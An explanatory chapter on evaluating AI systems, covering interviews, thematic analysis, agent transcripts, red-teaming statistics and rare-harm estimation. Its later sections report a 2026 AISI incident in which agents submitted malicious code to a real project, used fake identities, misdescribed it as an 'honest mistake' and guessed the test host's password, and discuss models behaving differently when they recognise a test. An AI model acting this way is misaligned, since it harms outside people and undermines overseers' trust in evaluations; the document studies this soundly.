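Qualitative methods can reveal problems that researchers haven't thought of and help explain results they already have. For example, doctors checking a medical summary for errors might approve every sentence and not learn that patients don't believe it and ring the hospital anyway. Researchers can't ask about this in a survey if they haven't thought of it, but a patient can bring it up in an interview. In the medical trial in *Nature Medicine*, reading 30 conversations helped show why people using chatbots did so badly.

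### Whom to ask and what to record

In a semi-structured interview, the interviewer prepares the main questions but also follows up on whatever the person says. Guven, Gårdhus and colleagues (2026) used this format in *Can AI interview?* to study how university students seek help with their studies. The interviewer first checked that the student had a relevant experience to describe, then asked six open questions that moved from concrete events to feelings to general reflections. Interviewers had to ask one question at a time, probe for detail, avoid leading questions and respect a refusal to answer.

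The hospital could begin interviews with "Tell me about the last time you used the system" and then ask what the patient did after reading the advice. "Was the advice helpful?" is a worse opening because many people will say yes to be polite.

A focus group is a moderated discussion among people with different backgrounds, often five to ten. A doctor can explain why a patient's request is hard to meet, and the patient can reply. But a few confident people may dominate, and patients are probably less willing to mention embarrassing symptoms in front of strangers. Researchers usually record and transcribe both interviews and focus groups, because someone taking notes tends to write down what they already thought was important.

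People often can't say what they want from software they have never seen, so researchers also watch them use mock-ups, or a "Wizard of Oz" version in which a hidden person plays the software's part. Reiter reports in *Understanding what users want from NLG* that colleagues used such techniques to study a tool that writes notes on medical consultations, and learned that clinicians wanted the notes to build up during the consultation. Free-text comments are even easier to collect. The same group learned from comments and interviews that users of a tool for predicting the success of IVF wanted to know why it ignored facts they considered important. However, researchers can't usually ask the writer of a comment what it meant, and outsiders need the company's permission to see the comments. Reiter's group has obtained permission twice, and once could not publish everything it learned.

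Reiter recruits experts and committed users, never crowdworkers or random students. This makes sense for learning what a good tool should do, but committed users can't explain why other people gave up on it. Purposive selection, which means choosing people for their differences, would suit the hospital better. In *Efficiency vs Depth in AI-Generated and Human-Synthesized Thematic Analyses*, Pechilis, Getahun and colleagues (2026) studied 17 Ugandan women recovering from surgery for fistula, a childbirth injury. Researchers had chosen the women to cover different regions and experiences of recovery. The hospital should similarly include patients who ignored the system's advice and patients who struggle with written English.

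### Thematic analysis, step by step

Thematic analysis is a common way to draw findings from interviews, focus groups and transcripts. In the version by the psychologists Virginia Braun and Victoria Clarke, the analyst reads all the material closely, attaches short labels (codes) to relevant passages, groups the codes into themes, checks the themes against the data, and then defines the themes and writes them up.

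The table shows the coding step for four comments about a medical summary, all invented for illustration.

| Invented comment | Codes |
|---|---|
| A. "I had to look up 'neoadjuvant', and then half the words in the definition." | unfamiliar words; looks elsewhere |
| B. "It lists the side effects, but I have diabetes. What will happen to me?" | wants to know own risks |
| C. "It had my operation date wrong, so I rang the nurse to check the rest." | found a mistake; checks with a professional |
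| D. "My daughter's a nurse. Once she'd gone through it with me, I was happy." | checks with a professional |

An analyst might first group these codes into language (A), personalisation (B) and trust (C and D). Rereading the comments shows that D isn't clearly about trust, because the daughter may have explained difficult words instead of confirming the facts. It also shows that three of the patients turned to another source before relying on the summary, which these themes don't capture. B may have done so too, but doesn't mention it.

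The analyst could therefore replace "trust" with "patients need a second source before they can use the summary". This theme fits three comments, and none contradicts it. It is also more useful than "trust", which only names a topic, because it suggests that the summaries may not save nurses' time as intended. With only four comments, this is still a hunch, so the analyst should look for patients who relied on the summary alone and ask later interviewees what they did after reading it.

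### Three focus groups on cancer reports

In *Effectiveness of ChatGPT in explaining complex medical reports to patients*, Sun, Reiter and colleagues (2024) used both focus groups and structured rating, so the two methods can be compared. Two cancer doctors wrote six fictitious reports of meetings at which specialists agree on a patient's treatment. The researchers then had GPT-4 explain the reports and answer questions that a patient or doctor might ask.

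Eight laypeople and five clinicians marked problems in ChatGPT's answers and rated them. The laypeople gave an average of 3.8 out of 5 for how well it had handled the question. The clinicians gave 3.2, but only 2.2 for whether the answer was good enough for clinical use. They marked 18 inaccuracies in 27 answers, about four times the laypeople's rate. One doctor also objected to the advice to "get your affairs in order", which implied that the patient was dying.

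The focus groups involved 23 other people, about eight per group, including patients, clinicians, computer scientists and health service IT staff. Each group discussed a set of answers for an hour. Participants complained about medical jargon and generic suggestions, and patients wanted to know what the results meant for them personally. Almost all the cancer patients said they would struggle to trust ChatGPT without checking its answers elsewhere. Patients also said they would prefer to ask a doctor or search online even if the technology improved.

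The focus groups raised 12 of the 14 issues listed in the paper's comparison, but privacy was the only one that no other method had found. Reiter credits the groups with raising issues that the researchers "had not really considered", such as trust and lack of personalisation. However, clinicians who marked the answers had already noted the lack of personalisation, and both clinicians and laypeople had mentioned trust. The groups missed two problems that people had found by going through the text line by line, including phrases such as "totally cure" that could mislead patients about their illness.

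But the marking exercise was partly qualitative, because it invited people to add comments. The average ratings alone would not have revealed any of the 14 issues. A developer who saw only the laypeople's average rating of 3.8 might have concluded that patients were ready to use the system.

Participants also wrote individual notes. Of the four patients who answered, two would ask ChatGPT about their own health, but only one would trust its responses unconditionally. The sample is tiny, but the hospital probably shouldn't assume that patients will avoid a system they don't fully trust.

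### Interviews conducted by AI

A language model can interview thousands of people in a week, which human interviewers can't do. Anthropic (2025) first tested its interviewer, a version of Claude, on 1,250 professionals. Researchers and the model planned the questions together, the model held the 10- to 15-minute interviews, and both took part in the analysis. The company then invited everyone with a Claude account to an interview. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*, published in March 2026, reports that 80,508 people in 159 countries took part within one week.

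Claude sorted the answers into categories. The most common hope was to do better work (18.8%), and the most common worry was unreliability (26.7%), ahead of jobs and the economy (22.3%). Follow-up questions sometimes drew out answers that a fixed questionnaire might have missed. Many people began by talking about productivity, but when the interviewer asked what that would make possible, they said they wanted more time with their families.

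With so many people, the 26.7% has a sampling margin of error of only about 0.3 percentage points, but they were all Claude users who chose to take part, which could bias the figure by far more. The question about hopes was "If you could wave a magic wand, what would AI do for you?", which makes it hard to tell how many people want nothing from AI. Each percentage also counts only the people who happened to mention that topic. In a later analysis, *What 81,000 people told us about the economics of AI* (2026), Anthropic used Claude to infer people's occupations from passing remarks, and the company recommends confirming the findings with structured surveys.

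Anthropic also has an interest in the answers. It chose the questions, used its own product to ask them and classify the replies, and uses the responses to improve its models and services. In its favour, it reported unreliability as the top worry and released the transcripts of the first 1,250 interviews, which others can reanalyse. It has also given three outside research groups access to a separate dataset on how people use Claude, and kept only limited rights to review what they publish. The study is a good source of hypotheses about what people hope for and fear, but much weaker evidence of how common those views are. Favourable figures, such as the 67% who view AI positively, deserve the most caution.

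Interviews are also a poor way to measure behaviour. In the first study, 65% of professionals said they mainly used AI to work with them on a task rather than do it for them, but in Anthropic's conversation records, only 47% of tasks were collaborative. These figures needn't match, because they cover different people and one counts people while the other counts tasks. But people may also describe their habits inaccurately, as developers in METR's study did when they wrongly believed AI had saved them time.

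Guven and colleagues tested whether an AI interviewer gets answers as good as a human's. They randomly assigned 41 students to text chats with either a trained but non-expert human or a small language model. The model asked more than twice as many questions, and the students it interviewed wrote about 65% more text. Nearly all the answers were relevant in both groups. The researchers found no clear difference in how specific the answers were, but with so few students they could have missed a gap of up to three quarters of a point on a five-point scale. *AInterviewer* (2026), another paper on the experiment, gives averages of 3.8 for human interviewers and 3.5 for the model.

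The comparison makes the model look somewhat better than it was, because the researchers discarded all four AI interviews from the first day. In those interviews the model repeated questions and once produced long passages unrelated to the interview, which the researchers then fixed. A larger model would probably do better than this one, which was small enough to run on the researchers' own computers.

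Participants' approval is not enough to show that an AI-conducted interview produced good evidence. In Anthropic's first study, 97.6% of people rated their satisfaction at 5 or more out of 7. But *AI-Conducted Interviews in Empirical Software Engineering* (2026), which examined 66 such interviews, warns that people can like an interview that produces shallow evidence.

### Reading what an agent did

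An AI agent is a model that takes actions, such as searching a database or editing files. Its work is recorded in a transcript, which AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* describes as the task instructions, the model's reasoning, its use of tools and the tools' outputs. Most benchmarks reduce the transcript to a pass or a fail.

In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) examined τ-Bench Airline, a benchmark in which an agent handles requests from a simulated customer while following an airline's written policy. Across 13 models, the average agent succeeded in all five attempts on only 20.8% of the tasks.

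The researchers looked for tasks that nearly every agent failed, and for tasks on which more capable agents did worse. They gave the transcripts and official answers to model judges, asked whether each result should have counted as correct, and then checked every task by hand. Of the 50 tasks, 25 were faulty. The official answer conflicted with the airline's policy in nine of them, and the simulated customer had ambiguous instructions in eight. The other eight had database or grading errors. On the 25 sound tasks, the average score was 40.0%.

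These figures imply that agents passed only about 1.6% of the faulty tasks all five times. Removing tasks that agents fail will always raise the score, so the doubling proves little on its own. The result is convincing because the researchers identified a specific fault in each task they removed, and another team had independently found many of the same faults.

The transcripts also revealed a difference between GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had similar scores. In the 13 sound tasks where the simulated airline customer pushes for something the policy forbids, GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely to give in and grant an improper refund, credit or upgrade.

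Kirgis and colleagues argue that better benchmark design can't replace reading transcripts, because designers can't foresee every shortcut an agent will find. The US government's testing centre at NIST, the national standards institute, had too many transcripts to read by hand, so it used language models to search them for cheating. Kirgis and colleagues recommend that people first read examples to work out what to look for, and then validate the model's labels as they would any model judge's.

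### Small samples and the analyst's influence

The most common objection to interviews is that 20 people can't represent thousands. This is a good reason not to report percentages from them, but finding a problem takes far fewer people than measuring how common it is. If a problem affects a share *p* of patients, and everyone affected mentions it, the chance that at least one of *n* randomly chosen interviewees will raise it is:

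$$1 - (1 - p)^n$$

If researchers interview 20 randomly chosen patients, the chance that at least one has had a given problem is 88% if it affects one patient in ten, but only 33% if it affects one in fifty. Interviews are therefore a good way to find common problems but can't reliably rule out rare ones. Choosing varied participants helps when researchers can guess which groups might have trouble.

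A second objection is that analysts find what they expect. Someone who already believes that patients distrust AI could easily have put comment D under "trust". Researchers can limit this bias by looking for comments that contradict a theme, quoting enough for readers to judge, and having several people code the same text. In the Ugandan study, six researchers went through three rounds of independently coding the same transcript, meeting to discuss their differences and revising the list of codes.

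Researchers disagree about whether to measure how closely coders agree. In reflexive thematic analysis, themes come from the researcher's own engagement with the material, so two good analysts may reasonably produce different ones. Other researchers see agreement as basic evidence that findings don't depend on who did the coding.

Hill, Dahil and colleagues (2026) found in *Large language models for thematic analysis in healthcare research* that simple agreement rates can be as misleading for transcript coding as they are for model judges. They had two analysts apply ten codes to a focus group transcript and compared the results with an expert panel's coding. The analysts agreed with the panel on 92.7% of decisions, but much of this agreement could be chance, because the panel had applied each code to only 7.8% of passages on average. Kappa was only 0.34, and the analysts found about a third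 of what the panel coded.

The decision to measure agreement between coders should probably depend on the claim. If the hospital reports that 12 of 20 patients misunderstood a term, another coder should be able to reach a similar count. If it tries to explain why patients ring the nurse, the quotations and a follow-up test matter more than a kappa score.

Interviews can take less time than expert annotation. In the Ugandan study, people spent about 15 hours analysing 17 one-hour interviews, so conducting and analysing them would take about 32 hours, not counting recruitment, transcription or translation. Having three doctors mark errors in 200 answers would take 250 hours.

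### Language models as analysts

Models can further reduce the time people spend. Versa, a system built on GPT-4o, required about 2.5 hours of people's time for the same 17 interviews. In *Large Language Models for Large-Scale, Rigorous Qualitative Analysis*, two researchers wrote summaries of comparable quality in 30% and 55% less time with a model's help.

Models seem to do best when people have already written the codes. Hill and colleagues gave their ten codes to three systems based on ChatGPT and Claude. The systems matched the human analysts' average kappa of 0.34, which is a low level of agreement. When the systems had to develop their own codes and themes, only one of the three was shown to be about as good as the human analysts.

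Models also tend to produce fewer and broader categories. Versa found 39 codes where people had used 54, and another system, in *Designing an Auditable LLM-Supported Workflow for Qualitative Thematic Analysis* (2026), found 10 themes where a person had found 19. The second system compared each new code with existing themes, which may partly explain the gap, because those themes could absorb ideas that deserved their own. Some readers may prefer the models' results. In *Large Language Models in Thematic Analysis* (2025), evaluators who didn't know who had written the codes chose the human ones only 39% of the time, although they praised the human codes' depth. The human codes were longer and less uniform, so the evaluators may partly have preferred the others for being tidier.

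Coding interviews into broad categories can lose the details that matter most. In *Evaluating Human and LLM-Generated Thematic Analysis in HRI for Vulnerable Populations*, Markelius, Dogan and colleagues (2026) compared Claude Sonnet 4.6 with a human analyst on interviews with 31 disabled students about support from robots and voice assistants. Agreement between the model's groupings and the analyst's was 0.23, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The analyst had a theme about power and control, but the model spread those passages over three themes. When a student worried that robots might be sexist, racist or ableist, the analyst's code mentioned ableism, while the model's was "AI bias and discrimination". However, the study had only one human analyst, so it can't show how much two people would have differed.

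Errors are more dangerous when they affect some groups more than others. In *Using Large Language Models for Qualitative Analysis can Introduce Serious Bias*, Ashwin, Chhabra and Rao (2023) had models code interviews with Rohingya refugees in Bangladesh and found that the errors were related to characteristics of the interviewees. Those models are long out of date, but good average accuracy still can't rule out this problem, so researchers should check accuracy separately for each group they want to compare.

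Models can also change what people said. Sadki's *Research in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* describes software that compares every quotation in a report with the original text. It flagged 17 quotations. Fourteen were false alarms, but the model that drafted the report had altered the other three. In the same project, the team compared a keyword search with a model's coding, and 15 of 19 codes had a kappa below 0.6. The team set a good example by publishing these failures and reporting most of its percentages only as lower bounds.

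Using a model to code 17 interviews saves about 12 hours, which is too little to justify the hospital not reading what its patients said. For thousands of comments, people could write the codes from a sample, have a model apply them to the rest, and check a random selection of the results.

### Do the findings outlast the model?

Reiter claims that qualitative findings can outlast benchmark scores. Hill and colleagues' transcript allows a rough test of this claim, because it records a July 2025 discussion of a proposed AI health tool, more than a year after Sun and colleagues' study. The seven patients again talked about privacy and the need for personalisation. Their comments on personalisation are weak evidence that the earlier finding still holds, because the facilitators had put that topic on the agenda. The patients were also discussing a proposal rather than reading a newer model's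 answers.

Some of Sun and colleagues' findings will probably last longer than others. American spellings, wrong web addresses and unexplained jargon are faults in the text that a newer model or better instructions could largely remove. Concerns about who sees a patient's records don't depend on how well the model writes. Trust is harder to predict. Patients said better technology wouldn't change their minds, but people are not always good at predicting their own behaviour, and they may come to trust systems they use every day.

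The same distinction applies to agent transcripts. Evaluators can learn little about later models from GPT-4 Turbo's tendency to grant improper refunds, but a task with a wrong official answer will mislead them about every future model until someone corrects the answer. Researchers could test Reiter's claim directly by showing new focus groups a current model's explanations of the same six cancer reports and seeing which of the 12 issues the groups still raise.

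## Adversarial testing for harmful behaviour

Most people who use the hospital's system want good advice, but a few may want it to do something harmful. Average scores are a poor guide to what those few could achieve, because they weight each kind of question by how often patients ask it. Even if the system handles 99.9% of patients' questions well, an attacker can look for one it handles badly, then use it repeatedly or share it online.

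Red teaming, a practice borrowed from cyber security, means trying to make a system behave harmfully in order to find its faults before other people do. Testers can simply try things and report what happens, but to get a meaningful number they have to plan the exercise like an experiment.

### Red teaming as a measurement

Suppose the hospital worries that someone could use its system to read another patient's records. It first has to define the harm precisely enough for two people to agree on whether it has happened. "The system reveals any detail from a record the tester has no right to see" is a much better definition than "the system leaks data", which is too vague. If the hospital tests a copy of the system that contains only invented patients, a program can search the answers for the invented details, and the test puts no real patient's privacy at risk.

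The hospital also has to decide which attackers to defend against. A suspicious ex-partner might spend an evening typing into the ordinary chat page, while a criminal group could run automated attacks for weeks. A system that withstands the ex-partner may not withstand the group, so a test result means little unless the hospital reports which attacker the testers imitated.

Different testers find different faults. A security specialist knows where similar systems have failed, and a doctor can spot advice that sounds sensible but would hurt someone. Members of the public bring a wider range of languages and habits. Programs can make thousands of attempts overnight, but they mostly try variations of what their designers thought of.

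Before testing starts, the hospital decides how much testing to do, such as 100 attempts to reach each of 50 invented patients' records. Searching the outputs for those patients' details afterwards is easy, but if the harm is dangerous advice, doctors have to read the answers or check a sample of a model judge's verdicts.

The report should give the definition of harm, the budget and the number of successes, and the developers should receive the full conversations so they can repair the faults. They then need to repeat the attempts that worked and add kinds they haven't seen. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2025) describes a defence trained against one automated attack. The defence resisted similar attacks fairly well but remained vulnerable to one that worked differently.

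A repair can also make the system worse for everyone else. A system that refuses every request is safe by this measure but useless. Beyer and colleagues therefore want researchers to report how often a system refuses harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as asking how to stab a balloon. The hospital could test whether its system still tells patients the maximum safe dose of a painkiller.

### Why attack success rates are hard to compare

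Researchers usually report the result of red teaming as an attack success rate, which they calculate in two ways. If 60 of the hospital's 5,000 attempts succeed and together expose 20 of the 50 patients, the success rate is either 1.2% of attempts or 40% of patients. Both are correct, so a supplier could report whichever looked better.

When researchers count the targets on which at least one attempt succeeds, the result depends heavily on the number of attempts. If attempts are independent and each has a chance *p* of success, the chance that at least one of *n* succeeds is $1 - (1 - p)^n$, the same formula as for interviewees raising a problem. With a 1% chance per attempt, this is 1% for one attempt, 10% for ten and 63% for 100. A system that scores 63% in a study with 100 attempts per target may therefore be as safe as one that scores 1% in a study with a single attempt.

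Researchers can't use this formula to convert one published rate into the other. Suppose that attempts always succeed against one target in 100 and never against the rest. The average success rate is still 1%, but more attempts don't raise it. Real systems probably fall in between, so researchers have to measure the effect of more attempts directly.

Repeated attempts also give the judge more chances to make a mistake. If a judge wrongly labels 1% of harmless answers as harmful, and testers count a target as a failure when the judge flags at least one of 100 answers, a system that gives only harmless answers will appear to fail on about 63% of targets. Beyer and colleagues recommend checking flagged answers by hand, particularly in studies with many attempts. They also recommend comparing attacks at the same budget, or comparing the budgets needed to reach the same success rate. The budget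 can be measured in attempts, computing or money.

Evaluations with equal attack budgets may still use different prompts. Public collections of harmful requests usually contain 100 to 500 prompts, and researchers often use only some of them, in one case only 40. If attacks succeed on 75 of 150 prompts, the 95% confidence interval runs from 42% to 58%, and it applies only to new prompts of the same kind. Most of the common collections consist of short English requests with repetitive wording, so results from them are poor predictors of how a model behaves in long conversations or other languages.

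Small technical choices also affect how often an attack succeeds. Beyer and colleagues ran one automated attack on a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, using several setups that a careful researcher might choose. The success rate ranged from 71% to 85%, depending on details such as how the software formatted the conversation. When they left out the hidden instructions that normally precede a conversation, the rate was 47%.

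Many researchers test a model by having it choose the most probable next word every time, whereas public chatbots choose partly at random. A model that looks safe in these tests may still produce harmful text fairly often when its words are chosen partly at random.

An attack's measured success rate also depends on which judge labels the answers. Beyer and colleagues had two widely used judges label about 5.3 million answers and found that the resulting success rates differed by up to 25% for some attacks and 24% for some models. A gap of that size could reverse a comparison between two models. Beyer and colleagues suggest that anyone proposing a new attack or defence should check about 100 of the judge's labels by hand.

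Definitions of harm also vary. One popular collection includes questions about drugs that are illegal only in some countries, so a model can score badly for answering a question its developer never meant it to refuse. Beyer and colleagues would limit shared collections to content that nearly all developers consider harmful. This makes comparisons between developers fairer, but it leaves out harms specific to one use, such as revealing a patient's record, so a hospital still has to write its own tests for them.

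Beyer and colleagues acknowledge practical reasons for these weaknesses. Some attacks need hundreds of thousands of model calculations per prompt, so requiring larger sets of prompts would shut out researchers with little money. Fifty prompts are also enough to show a very large effect. These reasons justify small studies that test whether an attack works at all, but they don't help a hospital choose between two suppliers whose rates of 4% and 7% come from different studies.

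### The AI Security Institute's incident in July 2026

Red teams increasingly test agents, whose actions can affect people outside the test. This happened in July 2026, when the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) was measuring how well seven models could find protected data in simulated computer networks. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of the 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

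In the worst run, Mythos 5 first tried permitted methods and failed. It then picked a real open-source project whose maintainer had no connection with the test, submitted a malicious change, and used fake identities to press for its approval. After an outside developer warned that the code was malicious, Mythos 5 called the problem an "honest mistake" and tried to add the code again, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). The maintainer did not accept the change, and AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm.

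Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports unsanctioned actions in nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs. One involved fake identities, and Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) reports that Anthropic called their use "a severe form of dishonesty". In six of the other eight, Mythos 5 repeatedly guessed at the password of the computer running the test.

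AISI accepts part of the blame. It had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' safeguards against cyberattacks, to measure the most the models could do. It had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, faulty instructions also ruled out the intended solution, but Mythos 5 sometimes behaved this way even when it had what it needed to solve the task properly. AISI's security staff noticed unusual traffic on 28 July, about three days after the behaviour began, and stopped the tests within an hour.

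To find out whether Mythos 5 had treated the maintainer as part of the simulation, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the incident with no internet connection. During long tasks, software summarises a model's earlier work, and the model continues from that summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the malicious submission and inserted as many as 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person outside the test. Another program then simulated the rest of the task.

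Mythos 5 continued the attack in all 25 runs with all 16 additions. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still did so in three of 25 runs. But when they stopped and asked it directly, about four additions were enough for it to say, more often than not, that the attack would harm a real person and was outside the task. So a hospital can't tell how an agent will behave by asking it what it should do.

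Six of the seven models in this comparison often attacked in situations where, when asked, they said attacking would do harm. This result depends partly on the question, since only three models showed a clear gap between answers and actions when the question was just whether the maintainer was real. The replays also began with the attack already under way, so they measure how reluctant a model is to stop an attack rather than how often it would start one.

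To measure that, the researchers tested eight models on 100 simulated security challenges. They counted how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the task, and examined the reasons the models gave for stopping short.

| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason given for not doing so |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical barriers |
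| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Harmful or outside the task |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical barriers |

Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 both scored zero, but GPT-5.5's score is much less reassuring. The model mostly stopped because it expected the attack to fail, and it often continued in the replays, where the attack was already in progress. The figure for Opus 4.8 may be too low, because 153 of its 200 runs ended early when it ran out of room for text. Opus 5 also simulated the scenarios and classified the results, which could have affected its own score.

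The choice of scenario can affect results even more than these details. Mythos 5.1 tried to deliver malicious code in only 0.3% of AISI's runs, but Anthropic found severely harmful actions in about 30% of its own simulations of the same model, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. The two tests used different scenarios and definitions of harm, so the figures can both be correct without either being the model's overall rate of misbehaviour.

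Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases similar to AISI's, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real outside systems. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had given them access. Anthropic's initial scan of about 141,000 transcripts missed one of the cases. A later search of about 481 million found no others as serious.

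AISI now requires a positive reason for giving agents internet access, and is introducing monitoring that can block actions during a test. It also concluded that containment shouldn't depend on the model behaving well. The hospital should follow the same rule. If its system can book appointments or message doctors, the test copy should have no working connection to the real booking system or to doctors.

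### When models recognise a test

Isolating a test from the outside world makes it safer, but also easier for a model to recognise as a test. A model that recognises a test may behave differently from how it would in ordinary use, so the results can overstate or understate the danger. It may attack because it takes its surroundings for a simulation in which nobody can get hurt, or behave unusually well because it suspects its conduct is being tested.

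In 89% of AISI's runs, GPT-6 Astra wrote in its reasoning that the simulated computers' responses were fabricated, compared with 24% for GPT-5.6 Sol and under 10% for the other models. It was right, so its 32% attack rate is hard to interpret. The attacks still broke the limits of its task, but we don't know whether it would have attacked a system it believed to be real.

Mythos 5 mentioned that it might be in an alignment test, a test of its conduct rather than its skill, in only 2% of runs. When researchers asked afterwards what the exercise was for, it identified such a purpose 45% of the time. Newer Anthropic models flagged a possible test of their conduct far more often and also attacked far less. XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic thinks better training may have contributed to the improvement, while AISI can't rule out that the newer models behaved carefully because they detected the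 test.

Anthropic has also measured test recognition by having investigators use tools that read a model's internal activity. A judge then scores how strongly any awareness of being tested is connected to what the model does. Awareness seemed to shape a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports these figures and complains that Anthropic hardly estimates whether this awareness made the model's behaviour better or worse, or by how much.

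The complaint is fair, because readers need to know the size of the effect. Suppose Mythos 5.1 attacked as often as Mythos 5 when it didn't suspect a test, and never attacked when it did. If it suspected a test in 35% of runs, its attack rate would be 39%. For the rate to fall from 60% to 0.3%, it would have to suspect a test in 99.5% of runs. Anthropic's 35% figure comes from different scenarios, so this is only a rough check, but it suggests that test recognition doesn't explain the whole improvement. A better experiment would compare results from more and less realistic versions of the same scenarios.

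Testers shouldn't dismiss bad behaviour just because a model said it was in a simulation. Mythos 5 said that a real maintainer was simulated, often for poor reasons. In 90% of its answers about whether the maintainer was real, it cited a file in the project that gives instructions to an AI coding assistant, but many human programmers use such assistants. Järviniemi and colleagues note that OpenAI has also found models describing their surroundings as simulated in 0.76% of its staff's real work with them.

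### Finding faults and giving reassurance

One confirmed failure proves that a system has a fault, but testing can't prove that no fault remains, because the next tester may try something new. If a thousand attempts cause no failure, testers can put a statistical limit on how often the system fails, but only for attempts like those they made.

Critics therefore object that red teaming often serves as reassurance. A company can hire testers for a week, fix what they find, and announce that it has red-teamed its product without explaining what the testers tried. Even an honest and impressive result can reassure people about the wrong thing. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 had the best score yet on an outside benchmark of resistance to malicious instructions hidden in the material an agent reads. Anthropic also judged the model's behaviour roughly comparable to that of Opus 4.8.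 The incident at AISI came a month later, and in AISI's simulations Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code more than seven times as often as Opus 4.8. The benchmark score may well have been accurate, but it measured whether outsiders could misdirect Mythos 5, not what the model would do on its own when a task was difficult.

However, adversarial testing does find serious faults, and people act on them. AISI discovered a kind of deception that it had not previously seen without specific prompting, and both AISI and Anthropic tightened their containment. It is less certain whether anyone has repaired the models themselves, because models may recognise when they are being tested. The criticism applies more to merely announcing that testing took place than to the testing itself. A supplier that reports no faults at all has probably not looked very hard. A hospital should ask its supplier which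 faults the testers found, what changed as a result, and whether the same attempts still work.

### Access, secrecy and strain on testers

Outside testers' findings depend on the access a company gives them. AISI could switch off safeguards and read the models' full reasoning, which was essential to its investigation. But companies can withdraw access. eWeek reports that Anthropic kept Mythos 5.1 out of AISI's testing before release and paused some outside cyber evaluations after the incidents.

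Companies may also control what testers publish. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers, who work for METR, disclosed these terms. For METR's investigation of the four earlier incidents, Anthropic agreed to much wider access, including to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and to staff permitted to share confidential information.

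Some secrecy is sensible, since a full description of a successful attack could help someone repeat it. Testers can share the details only with the people who will fix the fault, while still publishing their definition of harm, budget, success rate and terms of access.

Human testers may also have to spend days prompting the system for disturbing material and reading it. At the hospital, a tester could have to play a suicidal patient again and again to see whether the system ever encourages suicide. The hospital should let testers refuse this work, limit their time on it and offer them support. Programs can take over much of the repetition, but somebody still has to read the worst answers to confirm that they are harmful.

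## Estimating the rate of rare harmful outputs

A system can also harm people when nobody is trying to misuse it. Reiter's medical model, which gives harmful output 0.1% of the time, would produce about 1,000 harmful answers in a million uses. According to OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026), more than one billion people use ChatGPT each week. If each of them asked one question and 0.1% of the answers were harmful, a million people a week would get a harmful answer.

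Rates this low are hard to measure because an ordinary test may not contain a single failure.

### What a clean test rules out

Suppose the hospital tests its advice system on *n* randomly chosen questions from patients and finds no harmful answers. If each answer has an independent chance *p* of being harmful, the chance of this clean result is $(1-p)^n$. To find the highest failure rate that is still plausible, statisticians usually look for the value of *p* that would give a clean result only 5% of the time:

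$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The approximation works because ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p* when *p* is small. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

If 1,000 tests produce no harmful answers, the failure rate could still be as high as 0.3%, or 3,000 harmful answers in a million. Reiter's model would produce no harmful answers in 1,000 tests 37% of the time. Ruling out a rate above one in a million takes about three million tests with no harmful answers. If a doctor spent a minute on each answer, checking all three million would take 50,000 hours.

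A model judge could check the answers instead, but its mistakes weaken the result. If the judge misses 30% of harmful answers, the upper bound rises from 3/*n* to about 4.3/*n*. If the hospital fixes the failures it finds, it also needs new questions for the next test, because the fixes may work only for the old ones.

The tests must also be independent. *Measuring What Matters: A Framework for Evaluating Safety Risks in Real-World LLM Applications* (Goh, Khoo and colleagues, 2025) describes how Singapore's government technology agency tested two chatbots before their public release. The agency used 1,600 basic prompts and 33,600 harder ones, made by applying attack templates to the basic prompts. If a chatbot passed all 33,600, the rule of three would give an upper bound of about 0.009% on its failure rate. But the harder prompts include an average of 21 versions of each basic prompt. If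 a chatbot that handles one version always handles the others, there are only 1,600 independent tests, and the bound is about 0.19%.

Even three million independent tests can give a misleading estimate if the test questions differ from the real ones. Suppose 1% of the hospital's patients take a blood-thinning drug, and the system gives harmful advice to 10% of them, so the overall failure rate is 0.1%. If the test questions never mention the drug, the system could pass all three million, and a larger test of the same kind wouldn't help.

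Developers can reduce this problem by replaying requests that people have already made. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) forecasts misbehaviour from a simulated deployment that used the company's internal coding traffic. The hospital could replay questions patients have emailed to its nurses, although people may ask a chatbot things they wouldn't ask a nurse.

### Scoring the worst of several answers

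Because models choose their words partly at random, a patient may get a bad answer to a question that the model answered well in testing. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) criticises safety benchmarks for assuming that one response represents how a model behaves.

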